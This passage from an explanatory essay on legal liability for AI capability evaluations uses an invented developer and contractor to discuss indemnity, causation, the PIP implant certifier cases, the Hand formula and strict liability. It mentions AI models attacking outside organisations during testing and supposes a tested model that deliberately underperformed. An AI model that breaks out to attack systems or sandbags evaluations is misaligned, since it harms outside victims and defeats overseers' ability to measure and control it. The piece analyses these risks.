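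California wants OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the risky ones. The state's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if each of 80 incidents counted once, the penalties would total at most $200,000. The total could be far higher if a court counted violations another way, such as by how many people a misleading statement reached. The penalties would go to the government, and Hugging Face would still have paid for its own cleanup.

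As of early December 2026, no judgment or settlement has been reported in any of these cases. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

### Dividing the bill between developer and contractor

When a contractor runs the test, a victim can sue the contractor, the developer or both, and those two can then sue each other. Suppose Tern is testing a model for Northgate, the invented developer, when the model wrecks a shipping company's booking system and causes $3 million in damage. A jury finds Northgate 60 percent responsible and Tern 40 percent. In California, the shipping company can collect its whole financial loss from either Northgate or Tern. Their contract then affects how they share it.

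| Terms between Northgate and Tern | Northgate bears | Tern bears |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $1.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Tern's liability capped at $250,000 | $2.75 million | $250,000 |
| Tern promises to cover all losses | Nothing | $3 million |
| The same promise, but Tern and its insurer can pay only $1 million | $2 million | $1 million |

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and its value depends on how much the party giving it can pay. A large developer gains little from a small contractor's indemnity unless the contractor has insurance. The contract also doesn't bind the shipping company, which can collect from Northgate regardless of what Tern has promised.

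A developer may have to pay even if only its contractor was careless. A company that hires an independent contractor isn't normally liable for the contractor's negligence, but courts make an exception for some duties that can't be delegated, including the duty to take precautions in work that is dangerous by nature. In the English case *Bower v. Peate* (1876), a man hired a builder whose excavation damaged the house next door. Although the builder had agreed to support the house and pay for any damage, the court held the man liable to his neighbour because he had ordered work that was bound to be dangerous without proper precautions. A court might well apply the same rule to a developer whose contractor runs a capable hacking model without safeguards.

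Contracts work best if each party pays for what it controls. Tern should bear losses from a badly isolated network, and Northgate should bear losses from its own instructions or from how it trained the model. The contract should also cover mistakes by Tern's agent, which may run on a model from another developer. That developer's terms of service probably limit what it will pay for such mistakes, and Tern will have to pay the rest itself unless it has insurance.

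### Proving that a better test would have prevented the harm

A victim of a missed danger has more to prove. Criminals attacked the hospital with a model that Northgate had released because of Tern's wrong score. The hospital has to show that a competent evaluation would have found the capability, that Northgate would then have held the model back or added safeguards, and that this would have prevented the attack.

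Suppose the hospital is 95 percent likely to be right about the evaluation. If it is, there is an 80 percent chance that Northgate would have changed its decision, and a 60 percent chance that the change would have stopped the criminals. The chance that the whole argument is correct is:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 0.46

A civil claimant normally has to show that its case is more likely than not. Each step of the hospital's argument meets that standard, but the argument as a whole does not. The hospital might still win, because American juries usually consider whether a claimant has proved each element and do not multiply the probabilities.

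If Tern kept the transcripts, an expert can regrade them and show what a competent evaluation would have found. Northgate's published policy is good evidence of what it would have done with the correct score, if the policy commits it to something definite. A developer that reserves a lot of discretion can argue that it might have released the model anyway. This gives developers a reason to keep their thresholds vague, even though clear thresholds are more useful to everyone else.

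The last step may be the hardest, because Northgate can argue that the criminals would have used another company's model or hacked the hospital without one. Records of their conversations with Northgate's model might show how much it helped them, but if the criminals had stolen a copy and run it on their own computers, Northgate would have no such records.

Northgate could also blame the criminals, but courts generally don't excuse a careless defendant just because a third party committed the crime the defendant should have guarded against. Developers run hacking evaluations because criminals might misuse a model.

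The hospital might get around the 50 percent requirement by borrowing an argument from medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis had allegedly cut a patient's chance of survival from 39 percent to 25 percent. He would probably have died even with a timely diagnosis, but Washington's Supreme Court let his family sue over the lost chance. A missed capability resembles a missed diagnosis, so the hospital could argue that it had lost a 46 percent chance of avoiding the attack. However, some American states reject this approach, and those that accept it mostly limit it to medical cases.

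### When a certifier missed industrial silicone

The litigation over PIP breast implants shows how courts have treated an outside body that failed to notice a danger. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, secretly filled many of its implants with industrial silicone until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. PIP went bankrupt, so many of them sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP's quality controls under European law.

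TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It didn't examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued for €40,000, arguing that either step would have exposed the fraud.

In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. But if the certifier had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court accepted that certification exists to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because there was no sign that TÜV Rheinland had grounds for suspicion.

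French courts disagreed for years over whether the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. One disputed warning sign was that PIP seemed to have bought far less approved silicone than its production required.

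A court that applied the European test to Tern would ask whether anyone had reason to doubt the score of 12 percent. A warning in the notes of Tern's agent might count as a reason, even if nobody had read it. Tern's position is worse than TÜV Rheinland's in one respect, because PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, whereas Tern's own agent made the error. Tern's case would be closer to TÜV Rheinland's if the tested model had deliberately underperformed.

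American judges might first ask whether Tern owed the hospital a legal duty. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that the magazine had given its seal of approval. She had relied on the seal when she bought the shoes. The hospital had never heard of Tern, so it would have to argue instead that Tern knew its work was meant to protect people like the hospital's patients.

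The European Union has since required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. A rule like this helps both victims and certifiers because it settles in advance part of what counts as reasonable care.

### What a second test is worth

AI evaluators have few such rules, so a court may have to decide whether a particular check was worth its cost. The judge Learned Hand proposed a test for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York harbour while its attendant was away for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

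B < P × L

Suppose Northgate could have bought an independent rerun for $200,000. There was a 2 percent chance that the first result was wrong, a 5 percent chance that a wrong result would lead to harm, and a loss of $500 million if it did. The expected loss was:

0.02 × 0.05 × $500 million = $500,000

This expected loss is more than the rerun would have cost, so Northgate should have bought it. The calculation assumes the rerun would have caught any error. If it would have caught only 40 percent of errors, it would have prevented $200,000 of expected loss, barely covering its cost.

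Nobody has reliable figures for these inputs. If the chance of a wrong result is between 0.5 and 8 percent, the chance of harm between 1 and 20 percent, and the loss between $50 million and $5 billion, the expected loss ranges from $2,500 to $80 million. With a range that wide, either side in a lawsuit could find an expert to defend a figure that favors it.

With Northgate's other figures, the rerun would be worth its cost if the chance of an error were above 0.8 percent ($200,000 ÷ $25 million). Northgate would struggle to argue that the chance was lower, because one unchecked program had graded every attempt. It could point out that most of the corrections at Anthropic and METR did not change any decision, but those organisations had usually not relied on a single unchecked score.

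Northgate would also object that the price of the rerun leaves out the cost of delay. If waiting another week would have cost it $3 million in profit, the burden would far exceed the expected loss. But Northgate might have avoided the delay by ordering the rerun earlier, or released the model with stricter safeguards while it waited. It is also doubtful that a court should give much weight to profits from releasing a possibly dangerous product a week sooner.

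### Liability without fault

Hand's test counts everyone's losses, but a company may consider only what it expects to pay. If victims had a one-in-five chance of proving their case, Northgate would pay $100,000 on average for skipping a rerun that costs $200,000. It would save money by taking a risk that is negligent under the test.

Strict liability would change this calculation by making a developer pay for the harm its model causes even if the developer took reasonable care. The hospital would no longer have to prove what a competent evaluation would have found, although it would still have to show that the model contributed to the attack. Northgate would then have a reason to pay for any check that cost less than the harm it would prevent, including checks that a court would never have thought of.

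Courts already hold people liable for harm from some dangerous activities even when they weren't careless. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a new reservoir escaped through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The reservoir's owner had hired contractors and hadn't been careless himself, but he had to pay. The escape of an AI model may be comparable. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. He also proposed extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, because the developer might be unable to pay after a catastrophe.

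The law professor Ryan Calo argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to go this far under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push developers towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, another law professor, notes that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances. If a self-driving car runs a red light, nobody has to examine its software to conclude that something went wrong. The same reasoning could help a company hacked by a tested model, since a properly contained model doesn't attack outside companies. It would help the hospital less, because even a careful evaluation can miss a capability.

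Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, includes claims for both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit concerns a released product, so even a ruling for Florida might not settle who pays for harm during a test.

Europe is moving closer to strict liability for released products. A revised product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. People can claim for injury and some other losses from a defective product without proving carelessness, and a court can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim, so an injured patient might win compensation when the hospital couldn't. A developer can defend itself by showing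 that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. A model still in testing has not reached the market, so the directive would not normally cover a break-in during an evaluation.

The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage testing. If developers had to pay for every test accident but rarely for missed dangers, they would have a reason to test less or give models fewer tools and less time. This would prevent some break-ins but leave more dangers undiscovered. The objection is much weaker if strict liability also applies after release, because a developer that skipped a test would then pay for the harm it failed to prevent.

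Disclosure is a harder problem. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked had not noticed until the company told them. Under strict liability, telling a victim would be almost the same as offering it money, so a less candid developer might keep quiet. Disclosure can also start a lawsuit under a negligence rule, but the developer can hope to show that it was careful. A legal duty to notify victims, with a penalty for silence much larger than the typical claim, would make disclosure cheaper than silence if concealment had a reasonable chance of being discovered.

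Strict liability, on the other hand, might make internal records more candid. If the developer has to pay whether or not anyone checked the grader, a note admitting that nobody checked it matters much less, so the company has less reason to discourage staff from writing it.

Small outside evaluators would need protection from such a rule, because few nonprofits would review a frontier model if one missed danger could cost them $500 million. International treaties on nuclear power address a similar problem by making a plant's operator liable instead of its suppliers. Under a similar rule for AI, Northgate would have to pay the hospital and could recover from Tern only what their contract allowed.
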